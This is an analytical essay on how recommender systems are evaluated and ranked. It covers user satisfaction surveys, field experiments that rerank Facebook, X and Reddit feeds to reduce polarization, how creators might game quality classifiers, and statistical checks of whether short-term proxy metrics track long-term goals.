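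People who agree to be research subjects don't necessarily answer surveys. POPROX is a research platform that sends a daily newsletter of Associated Press articles to subscribers who have all agreed to take part in research. Many read only the headlines, so clicks are weak evidence of whether they liked a selection. The team therefore sends a short weekly survey with one question for each quality it wants to measure. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) reports "very low engagement" with these surveys but doesn't give a rate. Subscribers are unpaid, and the team is considering incentives. Payment would probably bring in more answers, including some from people who care more about the reward than about the question.

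### Wording, timing and habit

Different videos can rank highest depending on whether a survey asks if a video was satisfying, worth the time or good for the world. Kuaishou deliberately asks about the present moment. Li and colleagues contrast its question with questionnaires about long-term interests or values, and base it on a theory that people's immediate reports reflect their true feelings well. A viewer who is enjoying the fortieth clip of the evening can honestly tap "satisfied" and regret the evening afterwards. Much of the appeal of stated preferences was that users could answer with their longer-term interests in mind, but a survey about the present moment largely loses this advantage.

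Creators can also exploit the timing of a survey. If a video promises a revelation and never delivers it, viewers surveyed halfway through may tap "satisfied" before they find out. A survey after the video would reveal this trick, though viewers who left early might not remember enough to answer.

Some people answer surveys without thinking, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that TikTok users may respond at random. If a fifth of respondents choose between two answers by chance, a video that satisfies 80 per cent of viewers scores 74 and one that satisfies 40 per cent scores 42. The videos stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 32. Habitual answers distort the ranking more when habits differ between audiences. If the regular viewers of one genre always tap "satisfied" to close the survey, that genre will rise in the feed.

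### Predictions that fall back on engagement

In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Google later analysed more than two million survey answers. Users generally got further through items they rated highly, but those who got equally far through an item often rated it very differently. This is a good argument for surveying users, since completion data alone would not have shown those differences.

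However, the model that predicts the missing survey answers learns partly from the same behaviour. In offline tests, time spent was a weak predictor of satisfaction by itself, but adding it to the identities of the item and its creator improved the predictions considerably. Although the predictions are better on average, an infuriating video that holds people's attention could still get a high predicted rating, which is the same problem that made watch time a poor target.

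The reward also uses engagement directly. The system multiplies an engagement reward by the predicted probability of satisfaction, and sets the result to zero if that probability is below about 0.75. If the engagement reward were minutes watched, a 20-minute video with a probability of 0.80 would earn 16 points and a 5-minute video with a probability of 0.95 would earn 4.75. Among videos above the threshold, longer watch time can easily outweigh a higher predicted probability of satisfaction. The threshold mattered, because multiplying without it did not significantly increase satisfying engagement.

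In a live test lasting over a month, five-star survey answers rose by 0.48 per cent and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89 per cent. Because survey answers were scarce, the team relied mainly on a second model that predicted satisfaction. Satisfying engagement rose by 0.23 per cent according to its predictions. The second model had a different design and largely different inputs from the first, but it would still miss any error in the survey answers that both models had learned to reproduce. Dismissals of recommended items fell by 3.03 per cent, which is more independent evidence because the satisfaction model had not used dismissals.

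TikTok's team had a related difficulty testing whether its satisfaction model could order videos for one person, as a ranker must. Few people answer surveys about several videos, so the researchers could not test this directly with survey answers. They instead checked whether the model ranked videos a user had liked, shared or saved above other videos, a test that a model that only predicted likes would have passed easily.

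The three most important inputs to TikTok's survey model were language, region and device. These can help predict which users complain, but they are the same for every candidate in a user's feed. If the model used them only to raise or lower all of a user's predictions together, it would become more accurate across users without changing anyone's feed. These inputs can improve ranking only if the model learns how they interact with the content.

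### Creators who ask for good ratings

Creators already ask viewers for comments and copied links, and they could as easily ask for five stars if a survey appears. At Kuaishou's rates, a video with a million views gets fewer than 100 answers, so most of the people who hear the request can't act on it. But with so few answers, each one has more influence. If 20 of 80 respondents switch from "dissatisfied" to "satisfied", measured satisfaction rises by 25 percentage points.

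Google's model takes the creator's identity as an input, so a few dozen flattering answers might raise the predicted satisfaction for everything that creator makes. None of these companies' papers reports such a campaign, so this is a conjecture about what would happen if the survey affected ranking enough to be worth gaming.

### The user's own report and a stranger's label

Surveys and annotator panels both produce a small set of human judgments that a model has to extend to everything else. The table compares the surveys above with the labels in VCE, the dataset of emotions that silent clips evoked in paid workers.

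| | User's survey answer | Stranger's emotion label |
|---|---|---|
| Whose feeling | The person watching the feed | A paid worker |
| When asked | During the video or afterwards | After an assigned clip |
| Cost | Users' patience | About 30 cents in wages per clip |
| Who is missing | Users who ignore the survey | People unlike the workers |
| Easiest way to game it | Ask viewers for good answers | Exploit the model that predicts the labels |

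A survey has a clear advantage over a panel's labels because it records the user's own feeling. A video from a hospital ward may sadden most of a panel but comfort someone who has just lost a parent, and the platform could learn this only from that person's answer. The V2V workers' labels are a step further removed from the user, because the workers judged what other workers would find pleasant. The survey's advantage shrinks when the user has never answered one, because the platform then predicts that person's satisfaction from other people's answers.

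The panel's advantage is that researchers choose which videos the workers rate, and can include videos that the ranker never shows. Workers must rate even dull clips to get paid, so missing answers don't bias the average as they do in user surveys, though rushed answers remain a problem. Users can answer only about videos the ranker has shown them, and on Kuaishou only about those they did not immediately swipe away. If the ranker wrongly ranks a kind of video too low, user surveys will therefore provide few answers to correct the error.

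Surveys are much cheaper to renew because respondents are not paid. At Kuaishou's rates, an app with a billion views a day would show about 5 million questionnaires a day and collect up to 100,000 answers. At that upper limit, it would match the roughly 800,000 sets of answers in VCE in about eight days, and the answers would be about current videos. But questionnaires interrupt users, and asking more often may annoy the people whose satisfaction the platform wants to measure.

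Users' answers and strangers' labels can agree when the question is fairly concrete. Yu and colleagues report a strong correlation between the problems TikTok users mention in surveys and the company's safety monitoring, which uses crowdsourced annotations. Whether a video is sexually suggestive depends less on the viewer than whether it is enjoyable does, so the agreement may not hold for emotions.

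## Field experiments that change how feeds are ranked

Companies that rank feeds by survey answers mostly judge the results by more answers to the same survey. A randomised experiment can measure outcomes the ranking didn't use. Researchers randomly assign real users to different rankings, let them scroll for days or months, and then ask about their mood, their wellbeing or their opinion of people who vote differently. If the groups were alike at the start, the ranking probably caused any difference at the end.

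Most of these experiments took place around American elections, and they all measured affective polarization. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards a party's supporters from 0 to 100. Warmth towards the other party is a goal that engagement ranking does not account for, though feeling warmer is not the same as having a better life.

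### Broad changes to Facebook, Instagram and X

Around the 2020 US election, researchers collaborating with Meta put some Facebook and Instagram users on chronological feeds. They gave others fewer reshared posts, fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, or no political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as robust null effects on polarization and other political attitudes. The result for reshares is a little surprising, because Facebook staff had blamed long chains of reshares for spreading quarrels among strangers.

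Stray and colleagues report that a seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues moved some users' opinions in a conservative direction but left affective polarization unchanged. An experiment can therefore miss an effect of ranking if it measures the wrong outcome.

A field experiment can also miss an effect by changing the feed too bluntly. A chronological feed removes the quarrels that engagement ranking would have picked, but it adds recent posts from followed accounts, which may include other quarrels. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, therefore reranked posts by what they expressed.

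### A ranking target taken from survey scales

Their classifier came from earlier work by Jia, Lam and colleagues, *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. The team adapted survey scales that political scientists use to measure attitudes that may threaten democracy. Instead of asking people how far partisan violence is justified, for example, they had a language model judge whether a post supports it. They used eight such attitudes, including partisan animosity, social distrust and opposition to bipartisanship. The labels describe what a post expresses and don't directly measure how readers feel.

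The 2024 preprint of the X experiment, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports that the classifier's accuracy matched the level of agreement among trained annotators, and that using it to rank a fixed feed reduced polarization in a laboratory test. Stray and colleagues, however, cite the same work among laboratory studies whose effects are inconclusive and may not carry over to real use.

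For the field experiment, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that reordered their "For You" feed before it appeared on screen. The language model counted how many of the eight attitudes each political post expressed, and the researchers classed posts with at least four as "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity" (AAPA). These posts made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed, but the researchers had admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political.

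The study combined two experiments, each with its own control group that kept X's ranking. In the first, with 727 people, the extension pushed AAPA posts far down the feed. In the second, with 529 people, it inserted extra AAPA posts that matched the participant's own politics. The researchers couldn't access all of X's posts, so they took the extra ones from other participants' feeds. Both experiments lasted ten days, and the researchers used the first three days only to record a baseline.

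The table gives changes relative to the control group. Warmth and emotions are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | AAPA posts pushed down | AAPA posts added |
|---|---|---|
| AAPA posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, survey the day after | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
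| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Calm and excitement, asked in the feed | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotions, survey the day after | No significant change | No significant change |

Piccardi and colleagues equate the change in warmth to about three years of growth in American polarization at its long-run rate. They found no significant difference in this change between Democrats and Republicans. Because 74 per cent of participants noticed no effect of the extension, few of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

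It is odd, though, that the two effects are nearly equal and opposite, since removing nine-tenths of the AAPA posts should do more than adding a quarter, unless the added posts had unusually strong effects. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the later survey run from 0.2 to 4.1 points in the first experiment and from −4.8 to −0.2 in the second, so either true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate. Together, the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than either would be alone, but its size remains uncertain.

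### Anger in the feed and anger remembered

In the first experiment, the extension picked one AAPA post and put the in-feed questionnaire in the next available place after it. A control user might therefore answer the question about anger just after reading an AAPA post, while a treated user saw some other post there. The post users had just seen probably explains much of the five-point difference.

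The survey on the day after the experiment asked how often people had felt each emotion while reading social media over the previous week, on a five-step scale from "never" to "all the time". It found no significant change, and Piccardi and colleagues infer that the emotional effects were likely short-lived. That is plausible, but the survey was also a much cruder measure than the questionnaires in the feed, which participants answered about a dozen times on average using a fine-grained slider. A person who was slightly less angry on ten occasions may still remember being angry "half the time". Both measures covered only feelings while reading, so neither shows whether people felt better during the rest of the day.

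This matters for the emotion labels in VCE, because those annotators also reported their feelings straight after watching. A ranker that minimised the anger people felt in the moment would have chosen the feed with fewer AAPA posts, which had the further benefit of leaving people slightly warmer towards the other party a day later. A ranker that maximised pleasant feelings might not have favoured either feed, because calm and excitement did not change. An emotion target therefore has to include unpleasant emotions, some of which may matter more than others.

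Engineers also can't determine how much weight to give a momentary emotion label from the label alone, because it doesn't record the feeling's later effects. Warmth towards the other party still differed the day after, when researchers detected no difference in remembered emotion, so attitudes can change lastingly without a detectable lasting effect on mood. Ranking for wellbeing would require measuring wellbeing later and estimating how it depends on the momentary answers, which this ten-day experiment did not attempt.

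### The five rankers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues ran a much larger trial from September 2024 to February 2025. Their extension changed the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of desktop users at the same time. They assigned each of 9,386 people to one of five rankers or to a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings. They chose two of the rankers themselves and took the other three from a competition with expert judges.

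The two it chose rely on classifiers trained on human annotation. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had fine-tuned a language model on people's ratings of 11,973 comments from forums such as Reddit, Wikipedia and The New York Times. The result predicts whether a comment shows qualities such as compassion, curiosity or moral outrage. *Uprank Bridging* sorts posts and comments by the average of six constructive qualities:

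Bridging score = (reasoning + personal story + affinity + compassion + respect + curiosity) ÷ 6

*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* subtracts half of a "persuasion" score, which covers fearmongering, stereotyping and outrage, and half of a toxicity score, which covers insults, threats and similar content. Because several of these labels concern emotions the writer expresses, the two rankers come closest in these experiments to ranking a live feed by human emotion labels. However, nobody labelled the emotions that the posts evoked.

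The team had planned to include a seventh constructive quality, nuance, but dropped it because the classifier responded mostly to comment length. A ranker that used it would have promoted long comments, much as scoring models for chatbots can learn to reward long answers. Standard testing did little to reveal the problem, presumably because long comments in the test set were often the nuanced ones. On held-out comments, the nuance classifier had an AUC of 0.88, slightly higher than the 0.87 of the reasoning and curiosity classifiers, which the team kept. The team also dropped the classifiers for profanity, sexual content and flirtation because they flagged too many constructive comments.

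The competition's rankers change which posts appear as well as their order.

- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that GPT-4o judged ideologically surprising. One example in its instructions is Texas producing more solar energy than California.
- *Diverse Approval* replaces posts about politics and social issues with others on such issues that GPT-4o-mini expected both an average Republican and an average Democrat to find "valuable, interesting, and engaging". Nobody systematically checked these predictions against real Republicans and Democrats.
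- *Add News* inserts articles on topics the user already sees, from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15 per cent of the user's daily posts. It removes nothing.

The two Jigsaw rankers only reordered the first 45 to 50 posts that the platform had selected. An average post moved by about 30 per cent of the length of the list, or 15 places on X. The rankers could put a thoughtful post above an angry one if both were in that batch, but they couldn't bring in a better post from outside it.

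### Small changes in polarization and none in wellbeing

Across all five rankers, the polarization index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. If the index follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen treated user had about a 50.8 per cent chance of being less polarized than a randomly chosen control user. On the thermometer, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues equate this with two and a half years of rising polarization, but the thermometer result, taken by itself, is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

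The gap between how people feel about their own party and the other party can also narrow because they like their own less. Here, people warmed to the other party by an estimated 0.025 standard deviations and cooled towards their own by an estimated 0.028, though neither change is statistically significant by itself. Polarization is a proxy for something like civic peace, and a ranker trained to reduce polarization could succeed by making people contemptuous of everyone. These rankers were not trained to reduce it, and the same users also became slightly more trusting of people in general, which is somewhat reassuring.

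The other main outcomes were less encouraging. An index of users' experiences, based on whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly or seen something bad for the world, fell by 0.038 standard deviations. The evidence for this drop is stronger than for the drop in polarization, because the estimate is about three times its standard error, compared with a little over twice for polarization. The difference matters because testing ten planned primary outcomes makes it more likely that a weaker result arose by chance.

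The ranking changes had no detectable effect on wellbeing, which the researchers measured with the WHO-5, a questionnaire about how often people have felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. The estimated effect was −0.003 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.04 to +0.03, which rules out all but small average effects of these changes. But participants spent only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites in the monitored browser, and it would be surprising if reordering the posts they saw in that time affected how rested they felt. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a change that also applied to their phones.

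The trial also put questions in the feed, including whether reading the platform that day made people angry, sad or disgusted. Unlike Piccardi and colleagues, it found no effect on these emotions. That question received only about 2,300 answers over the whole trial, so the two findings hardly conflict.

The rankers differed from one another as follows. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 per cent level.

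| Ranker | Polarization | Experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042\* | −0.016 | −0.37\* | +0.48\* | −0.22\* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064\* | −0.46\* | +0.36\* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51\* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044\* | −0.068\* | −0.38\* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

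The effects on polarization of the rankers in the first two rows are not statistically distinguishable, so they are only weak evidence that demoting outrage works better than promoting kindness. Jigsaw also helped to fund both, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

*Add News* reduced polarization about as much as the better Jigsaw ranker, but it made people's experience noticeably worse and didn't improve their knowledge of the news. The reduction was similar to the 0.03 standard deviations Levy found in an earlier experiment that asked Facebook users to subscribe to outlets they disagreed with. To explain the worse experience, Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often unpleasant, and that *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* may have displaced posts from accounts users valued. Displacement doesn't fit very well as an explanation, because *Add News* deleted nothing,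 and *Diverse Approval* also replaced posts with ones from outside sources without making the experience significantly worse.

### Whether healthier ranking costs engagement

Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can reduce polarization without necessarily giving up engagement. In their headline results, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, about a tenth of the three minutes that participants spent there. If outsiders can increase the time people spend on X by reordering its feed, X was not already getting as much time as possible for a given level of polarization, and the usual assumption of a strict trade-off is wrong.

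The argument is sound, but the figures need careful reading. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024) registered the trial as *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, with total time across all three platforms as a primary outcome and differences between platforms as a further analysis. Total time fell by 0.19 minutes, or about 2 per cent, which is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Engagement therefore fell slightly or not at all on the measure the team had committed to.

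The headline figures also seem to describe only two of the five rankers. They match the pooled results for the two Jigsaw rankers to within 0.001 minutes on each platform. This is probably because the regression compares users with controls who have the same enrolment date and assigned start date. Controls were generally assigned the start date of the Jigsaw rankers, which began about a month before the others, so most users of the later rankers had no matching controls. A simple average over the five rankers gives a rise on X of about 0.13 minutes.

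The rankers behind that average had very different effects. *Diverse Approval*, whose target included the word "engaging", cut time on X by about a sixth. The best case for the claim is *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, which reduced polarization and left combined time practically unchanged. It raised time on X by 16 per cent but cut time on Facebook by nearly 7 per cent. Facebook once weakened its "bad for the world" demotions because the number of sessions had fallen, and a company that applied that standard would probably reject this ranker too. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why X differs from the other two platforms.

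Piccardi and colleagues' experiment is weaker support than it first appears. The preprint reports no significant effect on engagement and suggests that any effect would be small, but the raw rates make that less certain.

| Share of viewed posts | Control | AAPA pushed down | Control | AAPA added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 4.96% | 4.15% | 4.48% | 5.46% |
| Reshared | 0.74% | 0.46% | 0.52% | 1.07% |

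All four differences are in the direction a sceptic would predict, and the reshare rate doubled when the extension added AAPA posts. Rates like these vary so much between people that a sample of this size could easily miss a loss a company would care about. However, in an exploratory analysis, AAPA posts drew no more engagement than moderate political posts, while political posts in general drew more than other posts. Some of the lost engagement, if any, may have come from showing less politics rather than less hostility.

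The most direct evidence that demoting toxic posts can reduce engagement comes from an earlier field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues, *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*. According to Stray and colleagues, it gave causal evidence that toxic content attracts more engagement. Their own trial fits this on Facebook, where the ranker that demoted toxic posts reduced the time users spent on the platform. On X, the same ranker increased time spent more than the one that only promoted constructive posts, the opposite of what the toxicity experiment would suggest.

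All of this evidence comes from feeds that engagement ranking had largely assembled. As with Milli and colleagues' simulated feed, the results could differ if a platform searched thousands of candidate posts for the new target. The trial shows that a platform can shift its ranking modestly towards a different target with a small loss in the time users spend, and sometimes with no loss.

### Why the trials could not show creators' responses

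Six months is long enough for users to get used to a new ranking. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that this takes about three months, and they suspect that the effect they measured had settled. Creators had nothing to adapt to, because fewer than 7,000 people were using the new rankers, and those people were split between five targets.

Suppose a post reaches a million people on X, and 20 of them are in the trial. If a ranker hides the post from all 20, its author loses 0.002 per cent of the audience. The author can't see that loss in any statistic and wouldn't know what to change. Everyone in the trial therefore read posts written for the platforms' ordinary rankings, and the experiment measured the effect of ranking by a new target before anyone had designed posts to score well on it.

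The project's team expects a larger effect if a platform adopts such a ranker for everybody, partly because journalists and politicians would write more constructively to reach their audiences. Less polarized users may also share less polarizing material, which would then reach other users. Both effects are possible, but mathematical models of creators' responses also predict that creators will imitate quality wherever that is the easier way to gain a higher rank, and there are some easy ways to raise the Jigsaw score without improving quality.

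An example with invented scores shows how the trial's weights can rank a fearmongering post above a harmless one. The weights are 1/6 for each of the six constructive qualities and −1/6 for fearmongering. A short post that stirs up fear of immigrants scores 0.8 for fearmongering, 0.1 for each constructive quality and 0 for everything else, so its total is 0.10 − 0.13, or −0.03. The author then adds an anecdote about a neighbour and a polite opening sentence, which raise the score for personal story to 0.9 and the score for respect to 0.7. The total becomes 0.33 − 0.13, or 0.20, and the post now ranks above a harmless report that scores 0.15 on every constructive quality.

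People would game the other targets in different ways. *Challenging Stereotypes* would reward anyone who begins an attack on the Democrats with "as a lifelong Democrat", whether or not it is true. Piccardi and colleagues' classifier demotes posts that express at least four of eight attitudes, so a propagandist could avoid demotion by expressing only three. *Add News* is harder to game through the text of a post, because it draws only on 95 approved outlets. Instead, the raters who decide which outlets count as reliable would come under pressure, and the outlets would have an incentive to cover whatever topics their readers already see.

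Creators might defeat the rankers, but a platform could retrain its classifiers as new tricks appeared, and some creators would find it easier to write a respectful post than to fake one. The trials cannot show which response would dominate, however many users take part, because almost all of each creator's audience still sees posts under the old ranking.

Some members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for users of Bluesky and related apps. If enough people choose its feeds, creators will have a reason to write for those feeds. But people who choose a prosocial feed probably differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would no longer isolate the effect of the ranking. An experiment that randomly assigned whole countries or language communities to the new ranking target would keep a comparison group, and creators in the switched communities would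 still have most of their audience under that target. Only a platform could run this experiment, and it would need many communities for random assignment to even out the differences between the groups.

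## Statistical tests of whether a target still tracks its goal

A platform's own staff have data that outside auditors and academics lack, including every past experiment, the scores of items the ranker never showed, and users' behaviour a year later. They can easily check whether users who score high on the proxy also do well on the goal, but a gamed target can pass this test. Suppose heavy viewers of a streaming service are more likely to be subscribers six months later. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) suggests that free time could explain this, because people with more of it both watch more and stay longer. A more tempting thumbnail may get a busy person to watch more without giving them more free time, so it may not keep them subscribed. Staff therefore need experiments to learn whether *changes* that raise the proxy also raise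 the goal.

### Five tests in which clicks and retention move apart

A surrogate metric is a short-term measure that stands in for a slower outcome when a team judges a change. Surrogates are common in medicine. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) gives the example of doctors using counts of a type of white blood cell as a surrogate for deaths from AIDS. On a platform, a team might run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version of a feature. The surrogate might be clicks in the first week of the test, and the outcome might be whether users are still active after six months.

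Here are five past tests with invented results.

| Change tested | Effect on clicks | Effect on share of users active after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Teaser headlines | +6% | −0.8 points |
| Larger thumbnails | +4% | −0.6 points |
| Faster loading | +1% | +0.2 points |
| Fewer notifications | −3% | +0.5 points |
| Demoting clickbait | −5% | +0.7 points |

Suppose that within each of these tests, users who clicked more were also more likely to stay. Across the tests, however, the correlation between a change's effect on clicks and its effect on retention is −0.97. A team that launched every change that raised clicks would launch the first three. If the effects add up, this would lower retention by 1.2 points, whereas launching the last three would raise it by 1.4 points.

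Teams often combine several short-term measures into a "surrogate index", a formula that predicts the long-term outcome. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) lists two assumptions behind this method. Surrogacy means that once the index is known, knowing which version of the product a user had doesn't improve the prediction. Teaser headlines violate this assumption because a click on a teaser is a worse sign of interest than an ordinary click. Comparability means that the old relationship between short-term and long-term measures still holds in the new test.

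Gaming can break the second assumption even when the historical evidence is good. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, gives an example. Suppose activity on day 7 predicted activity on day 60 in past tests. A team could then raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without creating the lasting interest that used to accompany it.

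Most of the workshop's participants thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. They cited a Netflix analysis of 200 tests, in which the two-week and two-month results would have led to the same launch decision 95 per cent of the time. This is reassuring about retention but weak evidence about wellbeing, which could fall while people keep subscribing. The exceptions include changes to content quality and relevance, where gaming is most likely. When Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, users put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually came back less often.

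### Small tests can hide a reversal

A team never sees the true effects in the table, only estimates from samples of users. If one group happens to contain more people with free time, it will have more clicks and better retention whatever the change did. Averaged over many tests,

Observed covariance = covariance of true effects + covariance of shared sampling error

For the five tests above, the first term is −2.4. With a few thousand users per test, the second term, the error, might be +3.0. The observed covariance would then be about +0.6, and clicks would look like a good surrogate. With four times as many users per test, the error would shrink to +0.75 and the observed covariance would be about −1.65, which has the right sign.

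*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with clicks and purchases, which can rise together across users even though clickbait makes them diverge. In 96 comparisons at Netflix, cutting each test from 15 million users to one million made the line relating long-term to short-term effects about 50 per cent steeper, so the distortion was too large to ignore even with a million users per test.

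One remedy is to estimate the shared error from individual users' data and subtract it. Another is to split each test's users at random and measure the proxy on one half and the goal on the other, so that sampling error in one half doesn't affect the other.

However, subtracting the shared error can make comparisons between proxies less accurate. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) studied 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the fashion retailer Zalando. In simulations based on that archive, uncorrected estimates put two candidates in the right order 81.7 per cent of the time, compared with 64.3 per cent for the most aggressive correction. At Zalando, metrics that correlate with the goal across customers also tend to track it across tests, so the shared error helps identify the better proxy. Subtracting it narrows the gaps between candidates but leaves the other noise in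 place.

Clickbait is the opposite case, and Provenzano agrees that subtraction is appropriate for it. A team that suspects gaming can use the split halves to find out which case applies before correcting anything.

### PROXIMA and its 80 simulated tests

A surrogate that works on average can still mislead for some users. A change might greatly increase viewing among people who would have stayed anyway and slightly reduce it among those close to cancelling, so that total viewing rises and retention falls. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a reliability score that includes a check on segments of users:

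R = 0.6 × (ρ + 1)/2 + 0.2 × DA + 0.2 × (1 − FR)

Here ρ is the correlation between the proxy's and the goal's effects across tests, and DA is the share of tests in which both move the same way. FR is the share of "fragile" segments, where the proxy moves opposite to the goal's *overall* effect. For the five invented tests, ρ is −0.97 and DA is 0.2. If clicks moved the same way in every segment as they did overall, FR would be 0.8 and R would be 0.09 out of 1.

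The definition of fragility has a serious gap, because it can miss harm within a segment. Suppose a change raises clicks in every segment and improves retention overall, but drives away teenagers. The check finds no fragile segments, because it compares each segment's clicks with overall retention, not with retention in that segment. Amudala chose this comparison to match the decision a team faces, which is whether the proxy in a segment supports launching the change for everybody. A team looking for harm would have to compare proxy and goal within each segment, which would require far more data.

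Amudala tried the score on simulated tests made from two public datasets. Fifty of the tests are random slices of an advertising trial with 14 million records. Their main proxy is website visits, and their goal is conversions, such as purchases. The other thirty compare personalised with random recommendations on a short-video app with 7,176 users, where the goal is total watch time or retention. The table shows the results for the best proxy.

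| | Advertising | Short video |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability score R | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Correlation across tests | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Tests with proxy and goal in the same direction | 100% | 97% |
| Fragile segments | 13% | 68% |
| Launch decisions that match the goal | 100% | 97% |

The average of 98.4 per cent correct decisions is less impressive than it sounds, because launching was the right decision, judged by the goal, in 79 of the 80 tests. A team that launched everything without looking at any proxy would have done just as well. Choosing the proxy by plain correlation also gave the same results. On the advertising data, even decisions based on a proxy with a slightly negative correlation with the goal (−0.16) were all correct.

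The score rejected one candidate, the rate at which videos stop to load. Lower is better for that measure, so reversing its sign would have made it a nearly perfect proxy. The data therefore contain no gamed proxy for PROXIMA to detect.

Another problem is that the advertising slices all come from the same trial, so the true effect is the same in each, and the correlation of 0.42 must come almost entirely from shared sampling error. Amudala acknowledges that simulated tests are less varied than real ones and recommends trying the method on companies' own archives. The score might do better there if the team first dealt with the shared error.

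### Holdout groups

A holdout group keeps the old version of a ranking for months or years while other users get the new one. YouTube used one when it demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. According to Cunningham and colleagues, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but higher than the holdout group's after three months. When Facebook filtered out less relevant notifications, time spent fell at first and exceeded the control group's only after a year.

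Holdouts can also test engagement ranking as a whole. In 2016 Twitter began keeping some users on a chronological feed. A later paper found that these users saw about 38 per cent fewer posts per day than users with the ranked feed, and that the rate of "marginally abusive" posts in their feeds was about 8 per cent higher. The ranked feed also included quality terms, so this result doesn't show that ranking by engagement reduces abuse.

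A holdout can't detect harm that takes longer to appear than the holdout lasts, or harm that reaches both groups, such as angrier posts from creators who have adapted to the new ranking. Cunningham and colleagues note that the chronological holdouts measured effects on viewers but not on producers.

Long tests are an unrepresentative sample of all tests. Sigerson and colleagues report that teams usually stop ordinary experiments early if the effects are very large in either direction, so companies have little long-term evidence about their worst ideas. Some holdouts also bundle many successive changes, so a team that detects harm may not know which change caused it.

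### A goal measure kept out of training

A holdout comparison needs a measure of the goal that neither the ranking nor the launch decisions use. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general wellbeing. In another holdout test that year, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5 per cent higher with the new ranking.

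Even a survey of that size could miss a small effect. If respondents were split evenly between the two groups, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, but holdout groups are usually much smaller, which makes the survey less sensitive. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures like wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations in one to six months.

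A reserved measure also stops being independent once people select for it. Suppose a team tries 20 changes that have no effect on wellbeing and launches the one with the best survey result. On average, that result will be 1.9 standard errors above zero, which is almost enough to count as statistically significant. Surveying a fresh sample would expose the mistake. But if the company rewards teams for the survey result, they have a reason to look for changes that improve people's answers without improving their wellbeing, and a fresh sample would not reveal that.

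The choice of survey question can also compromise the measure. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. If so, agreement between the survey and those measures did not independently confirm either.

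### Fresh judgements of the top-ranked items

Extreme errors matter most at the top of a ranking, so a team can ask people to judge the items there. In 2020 an internal Facebook analysis compared posts' reach with users' survey answers. Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 per cent, were rated "bad for the world" more often than average and "good for the world" less often. A correlation across all posts could easily have missed this.

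The method can also raise a false alarm. If a feed ranks by both engagement and quality, a poor post appears only when its predicted engagement is very high. Engagement and quality will then look negatively correlated among the posts users see, even if they are unrelated among all candidates. To avoid this, the team should sample candidates from every range of scores, including posts the feed never showed, and hide the scores from the judges. Judgements of single posts will still not measure the effect of seeing many similar ones.

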